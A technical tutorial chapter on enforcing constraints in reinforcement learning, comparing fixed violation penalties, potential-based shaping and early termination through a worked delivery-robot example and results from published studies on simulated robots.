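Some harms don't come from any single action that a program could block. For example, a robot may startle a pedestrian by coming round a corner at a normal speed. The environment detects the harm only afterwards, when it's too late to block the action, but it can still reduce the reward or end the episode.

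## Setting a penalty for violations

When an environment can detect a violation but can't prevent it, the designer can discourage it with a penalty. The simplest kind is a *fixed penalty*, a constant p that the environment subtracts from the reward r at every violation. The learning algorithm stays the same because it still gets one number per step, and the designer only has to choose p.

In Gymnasium, a short wrapper can do the subtraction. This one assumes that the environment already puts an entry called `violation` in `info`:

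```python
class ViolationPenalty(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, p):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.p = p

    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        info["task_reward"] = reward
        if info.get("violation", False):
            reward -= self.p
        return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

The wrapper keeps a copy of the original reward because the penalised total may not show whether a violation occurred. With p = 6, the delivery robot gets a return of 7 − 6 = 1 on the direct route, which incurs the penalty. It would also get 10 − 9 = 1 by taking nine steps along a permitted route.

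### How large the penalty has to be

The direct route has a return of 7 but breaks the constraint once, while the permitted route has a return of 2. A penalty of p per violation lowers the direct route's return to 7 − p, which is less than 2 only if p is above 5. If p is exactly 5, the routes tie and the learner may settle on either. If p is 4, the direct route still has the higher return, 3, so the robot keeps entering the forbidden area in every episode.

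The general rule compares the best policy that respects the constraint, with return G, to each policy that breaks it. If a violating policy would return G′ without the penalty and commits n violations per episode on average, the penalty makes it worse than the permitted policy when

p > (G′ − G) / n

This condition has to hold for every violating policy, so the threshold depends on the policy that gains the most per violation, which may not be the one with the most violations.

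Suppose the warehouse also has a narrow aisle beside the forbidden area. The aisle takes 3 steps and returns 7 before any penalty, like the direct route, but the robot slips into the forbidden area on only 2% of trips. When it does, it incurs the penalty p once and the episode continues. The aisle's expected return is 7 − 0.02p, so the robot prefers the permitted route only when p is above 5 / 0.02 = 250.

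| Penalty p | Direct route | Aisle | Permitted route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 | Direct or aisle |
| 6 | 1 | 6.88 | 2 | Aisle |
| 100 | −93 | 5 | 2 | Aisle |
| 250 | −243 | 2 | 2 | Aisle or permitted |
| 300 | −293 | 1 | 2 | Permitted |

The reward at stake is 5 in both cases. The threshold is 50 times higher for the aisle because the robot incurs the penalty on only one trip in 50. If the chance of a slip were 0.1%, the threshold would be 5,000.

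Conversely, a designer who sets p = 100 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the robot should accept up to a 5% risk of a slip to gain 5. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend working out such indifference points and comparing them with the risk that people would accept. This is one of eight checks they applied to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Most of those functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks, which include this one.

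A penalty just above the threshold may also be hard to learn from. With p = 300, a trip down the aisle returns 7 in 98% of cases and −293 in the rest. The average return is 1, compared with 2 for the permitted route, but the standard deviation is 42. The learner would need about 1,800 trips to reduce the standard error of its average to 1, the size of the gap between the two routes. With p = 1,000, the gap grows to 15, and about 90 trips reduce the standard error to 15. This is a statistical reason to set p well above the threshold when violations are rare.

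Most designers don't know the return of the best permitted policy. They can still find a sufficient penalty if they know an upper limit on the return and have one policy that never breaks the constraint, even a poor one. The robot can't earn more than 10. If a scripted robot takes the permitted route slowly and earns 0, breaking the constraint can gain at most 10 over the scripted policy. A penalty of p = 500 is then enough to rule out any policy with at least a 2% chance of a violation, though it might not rule out one with a smaller chance.

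### Penalties that arrive late

So far the robot's rewards have had no discount. Discounting reduces the weight of later penalties. At γ = 0.95, a penalty 50 steps away counts for 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its full size.

Suppose the robot gains 5 now by skipping a brake check, and as a result rolls into the forbidden area 50 steps later. Discounting over those 50 steps multiplies the penalty by 0.077, so the penalty must exceed 5 / 0.077, or about 65, to make the check worthwhile. If skipping the check leads to a violation only 2% of the time, the penalty must exceed about 3,250. The effects of delay and low probability multiply, so a rare, delayed violation needs a far larger penalty than a certain, immediate one.

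Raising γ to 0.99 would lower the first threshold from 65 to about 8, because the penalty would then be discounted to 60.5% of its size. But γ applies to every reward, so the change could alter the robot's behaviour in other ways. The delay also slows learning. With one-step bootstrapping, the penalty's effect on the value estimates moves back about one step per trip, and here it must move back 50 steps.

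### Why a penalty differs from potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, such as a bonus when the robot moves closer to the customer. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose the robot gets an extra 3 for each step toward the customer and no extra penalty for stepping away. One step back and one step forward then give a total reward of −2 + 3 = 1, so the robot can collect more reward by repeating them than by delivering the parcel.

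Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these additions cancel because the agent loses the potential it gained from entering a state when it leaves. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted sum of all the additions is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't change that amount, so the best policy stays the same. The back-and-forth trick stops working because the agent now loses as much by stepping away as it gains by stepping forward.

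The cancellation makes this kind of shaping useless for enforcing a constraint. Suppose the designer sets Φ to −6 in the forbidden area and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1. The robot loses 6 when it enters the area and gets 6 back when it leaves to deliver the parcel. The direct route still returns 7, so the robot still takes it.

The environment never restores the reward it deducts for a violation. The penalty is meant to change the ranking of policies so that a route that was best no longer is. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any change that isn't a difference of potentials can make a different policy best in some task. This is a risk in ordinary shaping, but it is the effect the designer needs when a constraint is tight, meaning that the best unpenalised policy breaks it.

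The term "reward shaping" causes confusion because it is used for both fixed penalties and potential-based shaping. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), for example, use it to label their fixed-penalty runs in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which adds the value of Φ itself to the reward at each step, from potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ. A violation penalty resembles direct shaping.

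A designer can use both. Suppose p = 6 and the robot can choose only between the direct and permitted routes. The designer sets Φ to minus the number of steps left on the best permitted way to the customer, so it is −8 at the depot. Each step along the permitted route gets a bonus of 1, which cancels the −1 reward for that step, and the robot is less likely to give up before it finds the customer. The permitted route's return rises from 2 to 10 and the direct route's from 1 to 9. The gap between them is still 1, so the penalty works as before.

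Penalties for behaviour that merely tends to accompany violations don't have this protection. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed used some form of shaping. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A penalty meant to prevent collisions should apply to the collisions themselves.

### When a large enough penalty exists

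The thresholds of 5 and 250 came from comparing two or three routes. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result for tasks in which the agent must never enter a set of failure states.

Their theorem assumes that the task is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result, and that rewards are bounded and discounted. It also assumes that failure is permanent and that the agent receives the penalty p once, on reaching a failure state.

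The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. An agent can leave the kernel before it fails. The faster robot in the shield example is outside the kernel when it moves at 3 cells per step with 1 free cell left, because it can no longer stop in time. The last assumption is that an agent outside the kernel can put off failure for at most T steps.

Under these conditions there is a finite number p\* such that, for any penalty above p\*, every policy that is optimal for the penalised reward avoids failure from every state in the kernel. Such a policy also earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, so the agent gives up only the reward it must to avoid failure.

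The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel. An agent outside it will fail within T steps, so its value is at most the reward it can collect in that time minus pγᵀ. The designer can push this as low as they like by raising p. An agent inside the kernel can follow a safe policy, which never pays the penalty, so its value has a lower limit that doesn't depend on p. Once p is large enough, even the worst position inside is better than the best position outside, and leaving the kernel is never the best move. The resulting formula is

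p\* = [ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r₁ − r₂)/γ − V ] / γᵀ

Here R is the largest reward per step outside the kernel, and V is the lowest value of any state inside it under the best safe policy. The largest reward for an action that leads outside is r₁, and the smallest reward for an action that leads inside is r₂. Because the formula compares the best unsafe case with the worst safe one, it usually gives a larger penalty than necessary.

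Dividing by γᵀ has the same effect as the delay in the brake example. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, then breaks. A reward one unit of time away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. With a shelf of length 1 and a speed of 0.2, the continuous-time version of their formula requires a penalty above 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and above 39 if it takes three. They recommend penalising the first event that makes failure inevitable, which here is crossing the near edge. Any penalty above about 1 would then be enough.

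The task reward affects the threshold too. In a second example, a simulated satellite must not crash or drift out of radio range. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded it only for resting at a target point, any positive penalty worked. They then rewarded it for being near the target distance at any speed, which let it earn reward while moving too fast to avoid failure, and the necessary penalty rose to 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, staying safe meant losing reward, and the penalty for failure had to be at least 136. All the task rewards were small, with a maximum of 1 per step in the first two cases.

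In theory, there is no harm in setting the penalty far above p\*. A safe policy never incurs it, so the permitted route returns 2 whether p is 6 or 6 million. A designer who can't calculate p\* could therefore choose a very large penalty.

Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. For example, the delivery robot carries on after a violation, but Massiani and colleagues say their result still holds if the threshold rises to cover the reward the agent can earn afterwards. Randomness is harder to handle, and the theorem doesn't cover the aisle because the same action only sometimes leads to a slip. Massiani and colleagues expect a similar result if the kernel includes only states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbances occur. The depot meets this stricter test because the robot never slips on the permitted route.

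They expect large penalties to do harm if no policy is completely safe, and a small change to the example supports this. Suppose the permitted route also has a 0.1% chance of a slip, and episodes last at most 15 steps. The permitted route has a higher return than the aisle once p is above 263. But when p is above 17,000, its return falls below −15, which is what the robot gets by sitting at the depot until time runs out, so doing nothing becomes the best policy. Designers who accept a certain rate of violations may also find that no fixed penalty produces the rate they want.

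The theorem also describes the optimal policy, which a learner may never find. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy or the value function. In a network, changing the values outside the kernel can also change the values inside it.

### What happens in training

Experiments with neural networks are much less reassuring than the theorem. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a safe region narrower than the circle. Each step outside the region had a cost of 1, to which they added a learned estimate of the probability of leaving the region soon. They trained the robot with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 times this cost.

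The ant learned to maximise reward with a coefficient of 1, but incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. A value in between may have worked, but a designer would have had to find it without knowing beforehand where this fivefold range was.

Tessler and colleagues tried the same fixed weights on six simulated robots. To prolong the life of the motors, they required the average torque to stay below 25%. At each step they subtracted the torque times the weight from the reward, and they trained with PPO for a million steps. With a weight of 0.00001, all six robots exceeded the limit. The table gives the torque and reward for three other settings.

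| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, reward 94.4 | 32.8%, reward 16.5 | 2.4%, reward 11.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, reward 3,364.1 | 13.6%, reward 823.5 | 17.8%, reward 266.1 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, reward 2,610.7 | 15.7%, reward 865.9 | 14.3%, reward 329.4 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, reward 617.1 | 28.5%, reward 1,151.8 | 30.5%, reward 119.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, reward 2,989.5 | 13.9%, reward −0.4 | 13.9%, reward −2.4 |
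| Ant | 36.7%, reward 1,313.1 | 16.6%, reward 1,012.2 | 16.7%, reward 957.2 |

No single weight worked for all six robots. A weight of 0.1 brought four of them under the limit, but one of the four, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, lost all its reward. An adaptive method, which adjusted the weight during training, reached a reward of 1,547 on HalfCheetah at 26.7% torque, so the task was possible within a limit of about that size. Swimmer did worst with a weight of 0.1, losing most of its reward while using more torque than before.

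The Humanoid result is the strongest evidence against relying on a very large penalty. The largest weight produced the highest torque and the lowest reward of the three settings. In theory, a larger penalty can't increase the optimal policy's violations, so training must have failed to find a good policy.

The ant kept about three quarters of its reward, but this may not be a success. The simulated task also gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot stays healthy, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so an ant that stood still throughout would score about 1,000. The scores of 1,012 and 957 may therefore reflect the same failure as in HalfCheetah, where it is obvious because that task has no such bonus. Walker2d has a different problem. It met the limit without any penalty, so its constraint was loose in that run and a penalty could only hinder learning.

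Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion beyond reinforcement learning, arguing against fixed penalties for strict requirements anywhere in deep learning. In one example, they trained a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding an acceptable penalty took seven complete training runs, two to find a range containing it and five to narrow that range. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and none of the penalties they tried put the average at 70%.

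These examples aim for partial compliance, which is harder to achieve with a penalty than zero violations. A designer who can calculate the threshold for the robot doesn't need seven runs. But Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty doesn't state the requirement, and this applies to the robot too. Someone who lowers p from 300 to 200 because deliveries are slow allows the robot to use the aisle, yet the change looks like routine tuning.

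*OSIL* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive penalties for agents that learn from recorded behaviour rather than trial and error. On a simulated circle task, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1, the adaptive version consistently learned policies with lower costs, but its results also depended on the coefficient.

### Ignored constraints and agents that do nothing

In the first of two opposite failures in the experiments, the agent keeps breaking the constraint because the penalty is too small to outweigh the gain. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020), which applies reinforcement learning to chemical processes, describes such a policy as behaving as if it had no constraint.

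An adequate penalty can have the same result if the learner rarely experiences it. After 50 trips down the aisle, there is a 36% chance that the robot hasn't slipped once. Until it slips, the aisle looks like a safe route that returns 7, whatever the value of p.

In the second failure, the agent stops attempting the task. This can be optimal under the reward, as it was when p exceeded 17,000. More often, a better policy exists but the agent never finds it, because an agent early in training violates constraints much more often than a trained one, and so the same penalty lowers its return more.

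Suppose an untrained robot that leaves the depot delivers its parcel in 20% of episodes and enters the forbidden area in 30%. If delivery earns 10 and entering the forbidden area incurs a penalty of p, the expected return from leaving is 0.2 × 10 − 0.3p, ignoring per-step penalties, which the robot also incurs at the depot. With p = 6 the return is 0.2, so the robot has a slight incentive to keep trying. With p = 300 it is −88, so training makes the robot leave less often until it hardly ever moves. It then has no chance to learn the behavior of a skilled robot, which would deliver in 95% of episodes, enter the forbidden area in 0.1%, and average 9.2 with the same penalty.

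Tessler and colleagues give a similar explanation. The return rises as the agent improves, so a penalty that suits a trained agent may outweigh the reward at the start of training. The agent then learns only to satisfy the constraint and gets stuck there. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, the agents with the largest penalty got stuck in the same way.

An agent may commit few violations because it is careful or because it does little. A designer can tell which by comparing the agent's task reward with that of a policy that does nothing. For the simulated ant, the do-nothing policy would earn about 1,000.

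### Practical remedies

The first check is whether the penalty reaches the learner at the intended size. The best policy depends on the penalty's size only relative to the other rewards. If the delivery bonus changes to 100 and the step cost to 10, the direct route's threshold rises from 5 to 50, and a penalty of 6 is no longer enough. Dividing every reward by 100, including the penalty, leaves the best policy unchanged and gives a neural network smaller numbers to predict. This doesn't fix a penalty that is too large relative to the reward, because the ratio stays the same.

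Some learning programs also clip each reward to between −1 and 1. With p = 300, a step into the forbidden area has a reward of −301. Clipping turns this into −1, the same reward as any other step, and removes the penalty without an error message. To prevent this, the designer can turn off clipping or rescale the rewards so that the penalty fits in the range.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduces a way to make automatic penalty adjustment insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost. A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to check these scales by hand, and again whenever the task reward changes.

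A second remedy is to penalise the agent before it violates the constraint. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, the added cost term penalised the ant when it had a high probability of leaving the safe region. This spreads a rare, sudden penalty over the steps leading up to a violation. It also penalises some behaviour that would have been harmless, so the agent becomes more cautious than the original constraint requires.

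*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes some reward functions for self-driving cars that have a hand-set penalty for any collision, and others whose penalty rises with the car's speed at impact. With the second kind, braking lowers the penalty even when the car can't avoid the crash. But neither kind penalizes a near miss, so neither distinguishes it from a safe drive.

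When an agent can break a constraint by degrees, the penalty can grow with the size of the violation. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the square of the excess. This gives a smooth signal near the limit, but it penalizes small violations very little. Suppose the robot gains 1 for every metre that it cuts into the forbidden area and loses 10 times the square of the distance. Its best choice is to cut in by 5 centimetres. A coefficient of 100 reduces this to 5 millimetres, and no finite coefficient reduces it to zero. The designer can compensate by moving the boundary of the forbidden area outward by a small margin, so that the robot breaks only the stricter, artificial limit. Petsagkourakis and colleagues adjust such margins in simulation until the real constraints hold with the required probability.

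Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, provide some evidence that a squared penalty can be reliable. They square the amount by which the policy as a whole exceeds a limit, so a policy within the limit receives no penalty. They prove that training ends with a policy close to optimal and close to meeting the constraint, and they report that the method worked with a range of penalty sizes in a grid world. Their agents were trying to visit as many different situations as possible, and it isn't clear how well the result applies to ordinary rewards.

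The most direct remedy for the idle agent is to start with a small penalty and raise it in stages. The robot first learns to deliver parcels with little or no penalty. The designer then increases p, lets the robot adapt, and repeats until p is well above the threshold. With the aisle available, the robot would abandon the direct route almost at once, but it would keep using the aisle until p passed 250. It must therefore keep trying other routes throughout, or it may never find the permitted one.

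The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Tessler and colleagues' adaptive method started with a penalty weight of 0 on the six robots and raised it while torque was over the limit. It met the limit or came close on all six. But it also lowered the weight when torque was below the limit, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of starting gradually.

Raising the penalty makes stored rewards out of date, which is a problem for algorithms that learn from stored experience. A violation recorded when p was 10 still has a penalty of 10 after p rises to 300. If the program stores the task reward and the violation separately, as the wrapper at the start of this section allows, it can recalculate the penalised reward each time it uses the step. An agent with a small penalty will also break the constraint freely early on, so the method is suitable only for training in a simulator.

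## Ending the episode at a violation

A designer who doesn't want to choose a penalty can end the episode at the first violation instead, so that the agent loses all later reward. This is *early termination*. In the wrapper from the previous section, it takes only a small change to the `step` function:

```python
if info.get("violation", False):
    reward -= self.final_fine
    terminated = True
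```

The *final fine* is an optional penalty on the last step. If the designer sets it to zero, the lost reward is the only deterrent. The wrapper sets `terminated` rather than `truncated` so that the learner assigns zero value to everything after the violation.

### The forfeited return

Suppose the episode ends when the delivery robot enters the forbidden area on step 2. The robot has lost 1 on each of two steps, so its return is −2. Without termination, it would have delivered on step 3 and had a return of 7. Ending the episode therefore lowers its return by 9, the value of being in the forbidden area. The permitted route still has a return of 2, so it is now the better choice even without an added penalty.

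Early termination thus works like a penalty equal to the return that the agent forfeits. Deterring the agent from the direct route required a penalty above 5, so forfeiting a return of 9 is more than enough.

Unlike a fixed penalty, the loss from ending the episode scales with the rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the robot forfeits 90 instead of 9, and the permitted route is still better.

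The penalty also depends on when the violation happens. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 turns and the agent earns 1 per turn. A violation on turn 100 forfeits 900, but one on turn 990 forfeits only 10. If the agent can gain 20 by breaking a rule on turn 990, termination alone won't deter it.

### When the agent prefers to stop

Suppose the designer cuts the delivery reward from 10 to 5. The permitted route now returns 5 − 8 = −3. A robot that enters the forbidden area on step 2 still gets −2, so it learns to break the rule to stop losing reward.

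Without termination, the direct route would return 2, which is still 5 more than the permitted route's −3. But the robot now forfeits only 4 by entering the forbidden area, so entering returns −2 and is still better than the permitted route by 1. A final fine above 1 makes the permitted route better. With a fine of 2, for example, entering the area returns −4 and the robot takes the permitted route.

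Keeping the robot out of the narrow aisle takes a much larger fine. With the original delivery reward of 10, the robot gets 7 on 98% of trips and −2 on the 2% when it slips. Its expected return is 6.86 − 0.04 = 6.82, which is 4.82 more than on the permitted route. Each unit of final fine lowers this average by only 0.02, so the fine has to exceed 4.82 / 0.02 = 241 to make the permitted route better.

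| Violating route | Delivery reward | Total loss needed per violation | Return forfeited | Final fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | More than 5 | 9 | None |
| Direct | 5 | More than 5 | 4 | More than 1 |
| Aisle | 10 | More than 250 | 9 | More than 241 |
| Aisle | 5 | More than 250 | 4 | More than 246 |

For rare violations, then, termination replaces only a small part of the penalty, and the designer has to choose a number after all.

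The incentive to stop early is stronger for an untrained robot. If it wanders for the full 15 steps without finding the customer, it gets −15. If it drives into the forbidden area on step 2, it gets −2. Until it discovers how to deliver, the violation is the best outcome it has found, even when a delivery is worth 10. A final penalty above 13 would make the violation score worse than wandering for all 15 steps.

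The underlying problem is that the agent receives zero reward after an episode ends. That is worse than continuing if the agent expects positive rewards, but better if it expects negative ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a formal version of this for idealised agents, which avoid their own end when their rewards are positive and seek it when they are negative.

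Researchers have documented the problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy recorded behaviour. A neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the recordings, and the agent's reward is a function of D. A common choice, log D, is never positive. Even if the agent's steps are indistinguishable from the recorded ones, D is 0.5 and the agent loses 0.69 per step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the result *termination bias*: the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can to avoid further losses. In the paper's experiments, a standard imitation algorithm with this reward failed to learn tasks in which an episode could end in several ways.

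Another common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative and encourages the agent to prolong the episode. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces both biases to the implicit reward of zero after the episode ends, and corrects them by learning a reward for the state that follows. However, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that this correction doesn't handle tasks where an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. The delivery robot has this problem, because its episode ends either when it delivers or when it enters the forbidden area. But its designer knows which ending is the violation and can apply the penalty only to that one.

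*DERAIL* (2020) includes two simple tests for such biases. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one test and −1 in the other. A correct learner keeps going when the reward is +1 and ends the episode when it is −1, while a biased learner makes the same choice in both tests.

### Survival bonuses

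Many simulated walking tasks include a *survival bonus*, also called an alive bonus, which is a constant reward for every step before the robot falls. The bonus makes the rest of the episode more valuable, so the robot loses more reward by falling.

Suppose a delivery is worth 5 and the designer adds a bonus of b per step. The permitted route returns −3 + 8b, and entering the forbidden area returns −2 + 2b. The permitted route is better when b is above 1/6. But if b is above 1, the robot gains reward on every step and has a reason to delay the delivery. With b = 2 and a limit of 15 steps, it gets 13 by delivering on step 8 and 20 by delivering on step 15.

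Agents can also become too cautious in real tasks. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a paper on training a legged robot to cross obstacles, reports that policies trained from scratch tend to halt in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. The reward for following a commanded speed is an exponential function of the error, so it stays above zero even when the robot stands still. A common remedy is an extra reward for getting closer to a goal, but this robot cannot measure its position.

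A survival bonus can still help at the start of training. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which teaches robots to fall softly, adds a constant to the reward so that the agent gets positive rewards from the beginning. The bonus also makes experiments harder to interpret, because the task reward then includes a reward for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed the bonus from the rewards for three simulated robots for this reason.

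### The early-terminated MDP

Sun and colleagues developed early termination into a general way of solving constrained problems. They start with a CMDP that has a fixed number of steps and a limit C on total cost, and convert it into an *early-terminated MDP*:

1. They add the total cost so far, b, to the state.
2. As long as b is at most C, actions and rewards work as before.
3. When b exceeds C, the agent moves to a new end state that it can't leave and receives one last reward, rₑ.

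The result is an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. Sun and colleagues prove that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy for this MDP is also best for the original constrained problem.

The proof divides policies into those that stay within the limit and those that exceed it. A policy within the limit never reaches the new end state, so it has the same return in both problems. A policy that exceeds the limit gets its rewards up to the violation, plus rₑ. The designer can lower rₑ until even the best of these policies does worse than the best policy within the limit. For the delivery robot, entering the forbidden area gives a return of −2 + rₑ. If a delivery is worth 10, rₑ must be below 4, so zero is low enough. If a delivery is worth 5, rₑ must be below −1, which matches the fine calculated earlier.

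This argument assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so each policy either always exceeds the limit or never does. The aisle route does neither, because the robot slips only on some trips. Suppose the designer allows an average of 0.05 violations per episode. The aisle averages 0.02 and returns 7, so it is the correct solution to the CMDP. But with a final fine of 300, termination lowers its expected return to 6.82 − 6 = 0.82, and the robot takes the permitted route. The results differ because early termination applies the limit to each episode, while the CMDP applies it to the average over episodes.

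Ending the episode can also make learning faster, since the agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation. Sun and colleagues analyse the case where an agent that enters a forbidden state can never return to the permitted ones. They measure *regret*, which is how much less total reward a learner collects than the best policy would. In a problem with |S| states, of which |F| are forbidden, the worst-case regret without termination is at least |S| / (|S| − |F| + 1) times the worst-case regret with it. If 40 of 100 states are forbidden, this factor is 100/61, or about 1.6. It doesn't include the saving from shorter episodes.

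They tested the method in mazes 16 units wide. The agent started in the centre and had 32 steps to reach a target on the right edge without touching lava. It got +30 for each step at the target and −0.1 for each step elsewhere. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded.

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions | 2 | 2 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4 | 0 |
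| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination with a context network | 10 | 8 |

Early termination was only part of the reason for this result. The successful agent also had a *context network*, which summarised its last few steps and helped it apply what it had learned to unfamiliar states. In a separate test where every episode started from the same place, TD3 did much better with this network than without it.

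The evidence from simulated walking robots is clearer. Sun and colleagues trained Hopper, Walker and Humanoid with and without termination at a fall. They removed the survival bonus during training because it would have made the comparison unfair. TD3 learned to walk only when a fall ended the episode, with or without a context network. The constraint is loose here, so termination mainly keeps the learner from collecting experience after it has fallen. *RDGen* (2026) uses termination for the same purpose with a robot arm, resetting the simulator after unsafe contact with the table or any other state from which the arm can't recover.

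In an appendix, Sun and colleagues describe a task that their shortcut of treating the budget as zero can't solve. A forbidden strip surrounds the agent's starting point, the goal lies outside it, and the budget allows one crossing. With the budget set to zero, the episode ends whenever the agent enters the strip, so it never learns how to behave on the other side.

### How large the final fine must be

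The result from Sun and colleagues requires rₑ to be "low enough" but doesn't specify a value. They used −10 in the mazes and −1 elsewhere, and found that lower values led to fewer violations but also less task reward.

Thomas and colleagues derive an explicit bound, also for deterministic tasks. In their version, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and gets −C on every step forever. With a discount factor γ, this is the same as ending the episode in a state with value −C/(1 − γ). They assume that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps. Safe actions are then always better than unsafe ones if

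C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

As in Massiani and colleagues' proof, the derivation compares the best outcome of the unsafe action, in which the agent receives r_max for H steps and −C from then on, with the worst outcome of the safe action, in which it receives r_min forever. The bound is the value of C at which the two discounted totals are equal.

The delivery robot's rewards range from −1 on an ordinary step to 9 on the step that delivers. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1, C must exceed 10/0.99 − 9 = 1.10, so the end state needs a value below about −110. The robot doesn't actually need a fine at all on the direct route. The bound is high because it allows for a safe policy that loses 1 on every step forever, but a program can calculate the bound without knowing the best policy. Thomas and colleagues' program tracks the smallest and largest rewards it has seen and updates C as training proceeds.

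Adding a survival bonus of k to every ordinary reward lowers the bound on C by k, because the first term of the formula stays the same and r_max rises by k. Either the final fine or the bonus can make staying safe more attractive than ending the episode. But the bonus also rewards delay, so the fine is usually better for a task that the agent should finish quickly.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, using a learned model of each robot's motion to predict ten steps ahead. A version with C = 0, which relied on termination alone, learned about as quickly but committed more violations. When they set C by hand, larger values reduced violations substantially but made reward grow more slowly. *ROSARL* (2023) reports a similar trade-off. Its algorithm estimates, during training, the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimise its chance of reaching an unsafe state.

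Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random transitions, which they didn't test. In this extension, an action is acceptable if its risk of eventual violation is below p, and unacceptable if it causes a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C gives a usable bound only if qγᴴ is greater than p. A designer can therefore use it to separate nearly safe actions from clearly dangerous ones, but not two actions with similar risks.

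### States the agent never visits

Early termination limits what an agent can learn. If an untrained agent has a 10% chance of a violation on each step, its episodes last 10 steps on average, and only 0.5% last beyond step 50. The agent will hardly ever reach a goal that is 50 steps away.

Sun and colleagues call this *limited state visitation*. In their simple navigation task, a random agent covered a much smaller area when lava ended the episode than when the agent could walk through the lava. This is why they added the context network.

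Ending every episode when the robot enters the forbidden area also gives it no practice at leaving. If the trained robot is later pushed into the area by accident, it may act unpredictably and even drive further in. This rules out termination for some tasks. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a robot to fall safely and get up again, so it lets episodes continue after collisions and ends them only when joint or body speeds exceed their limits.

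One compromise is to end the episode only some of the time. *Stubborn* (2026) trains humanoid robots to follow reference motions. When the robot strays too far from the reference, each step has a set probability of ending the episode until the robot gets back within the limits. With a probability of 1%, for example, a robot that stays outside the limits has 100 steps on average to recover. The designer chooses the probability to match how long a recovery physically takes.

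Designers can also introduce the terminations gradually. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) ends episodes when the robot exceeds its hardware limits, but phases these terminations in during training so that the robot can learn the basic movement first and learning doesn't stagnate. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also switches terminations on during training, either after a set number of iterations or some time after the robot has learned to follow its reference motion. Like a penalty that rises in stages, both approaches allow more violations early on, so they are suitable only in a simulator.

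### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) developed *Constraints as Terminations* (CaT) for walking robots with dozens of constraints. When a robot violates a constraint, it loses a share of its future reward that grows with the size of the violation.

At each step, the program measures how far each constraint i exceeds its limit. It then calculates a termination probability

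δ = maxᵢ [ pᵢ × min(excessᵢ / scaleᵢ, 1) ]

The excess is zero if the robot is within the limit. The scale is a moving average of the largest excess in each recent batch of training data. pᵢ is the highest termination probability the designer allows for constraint i. The program uses only the constraint with the highest result.

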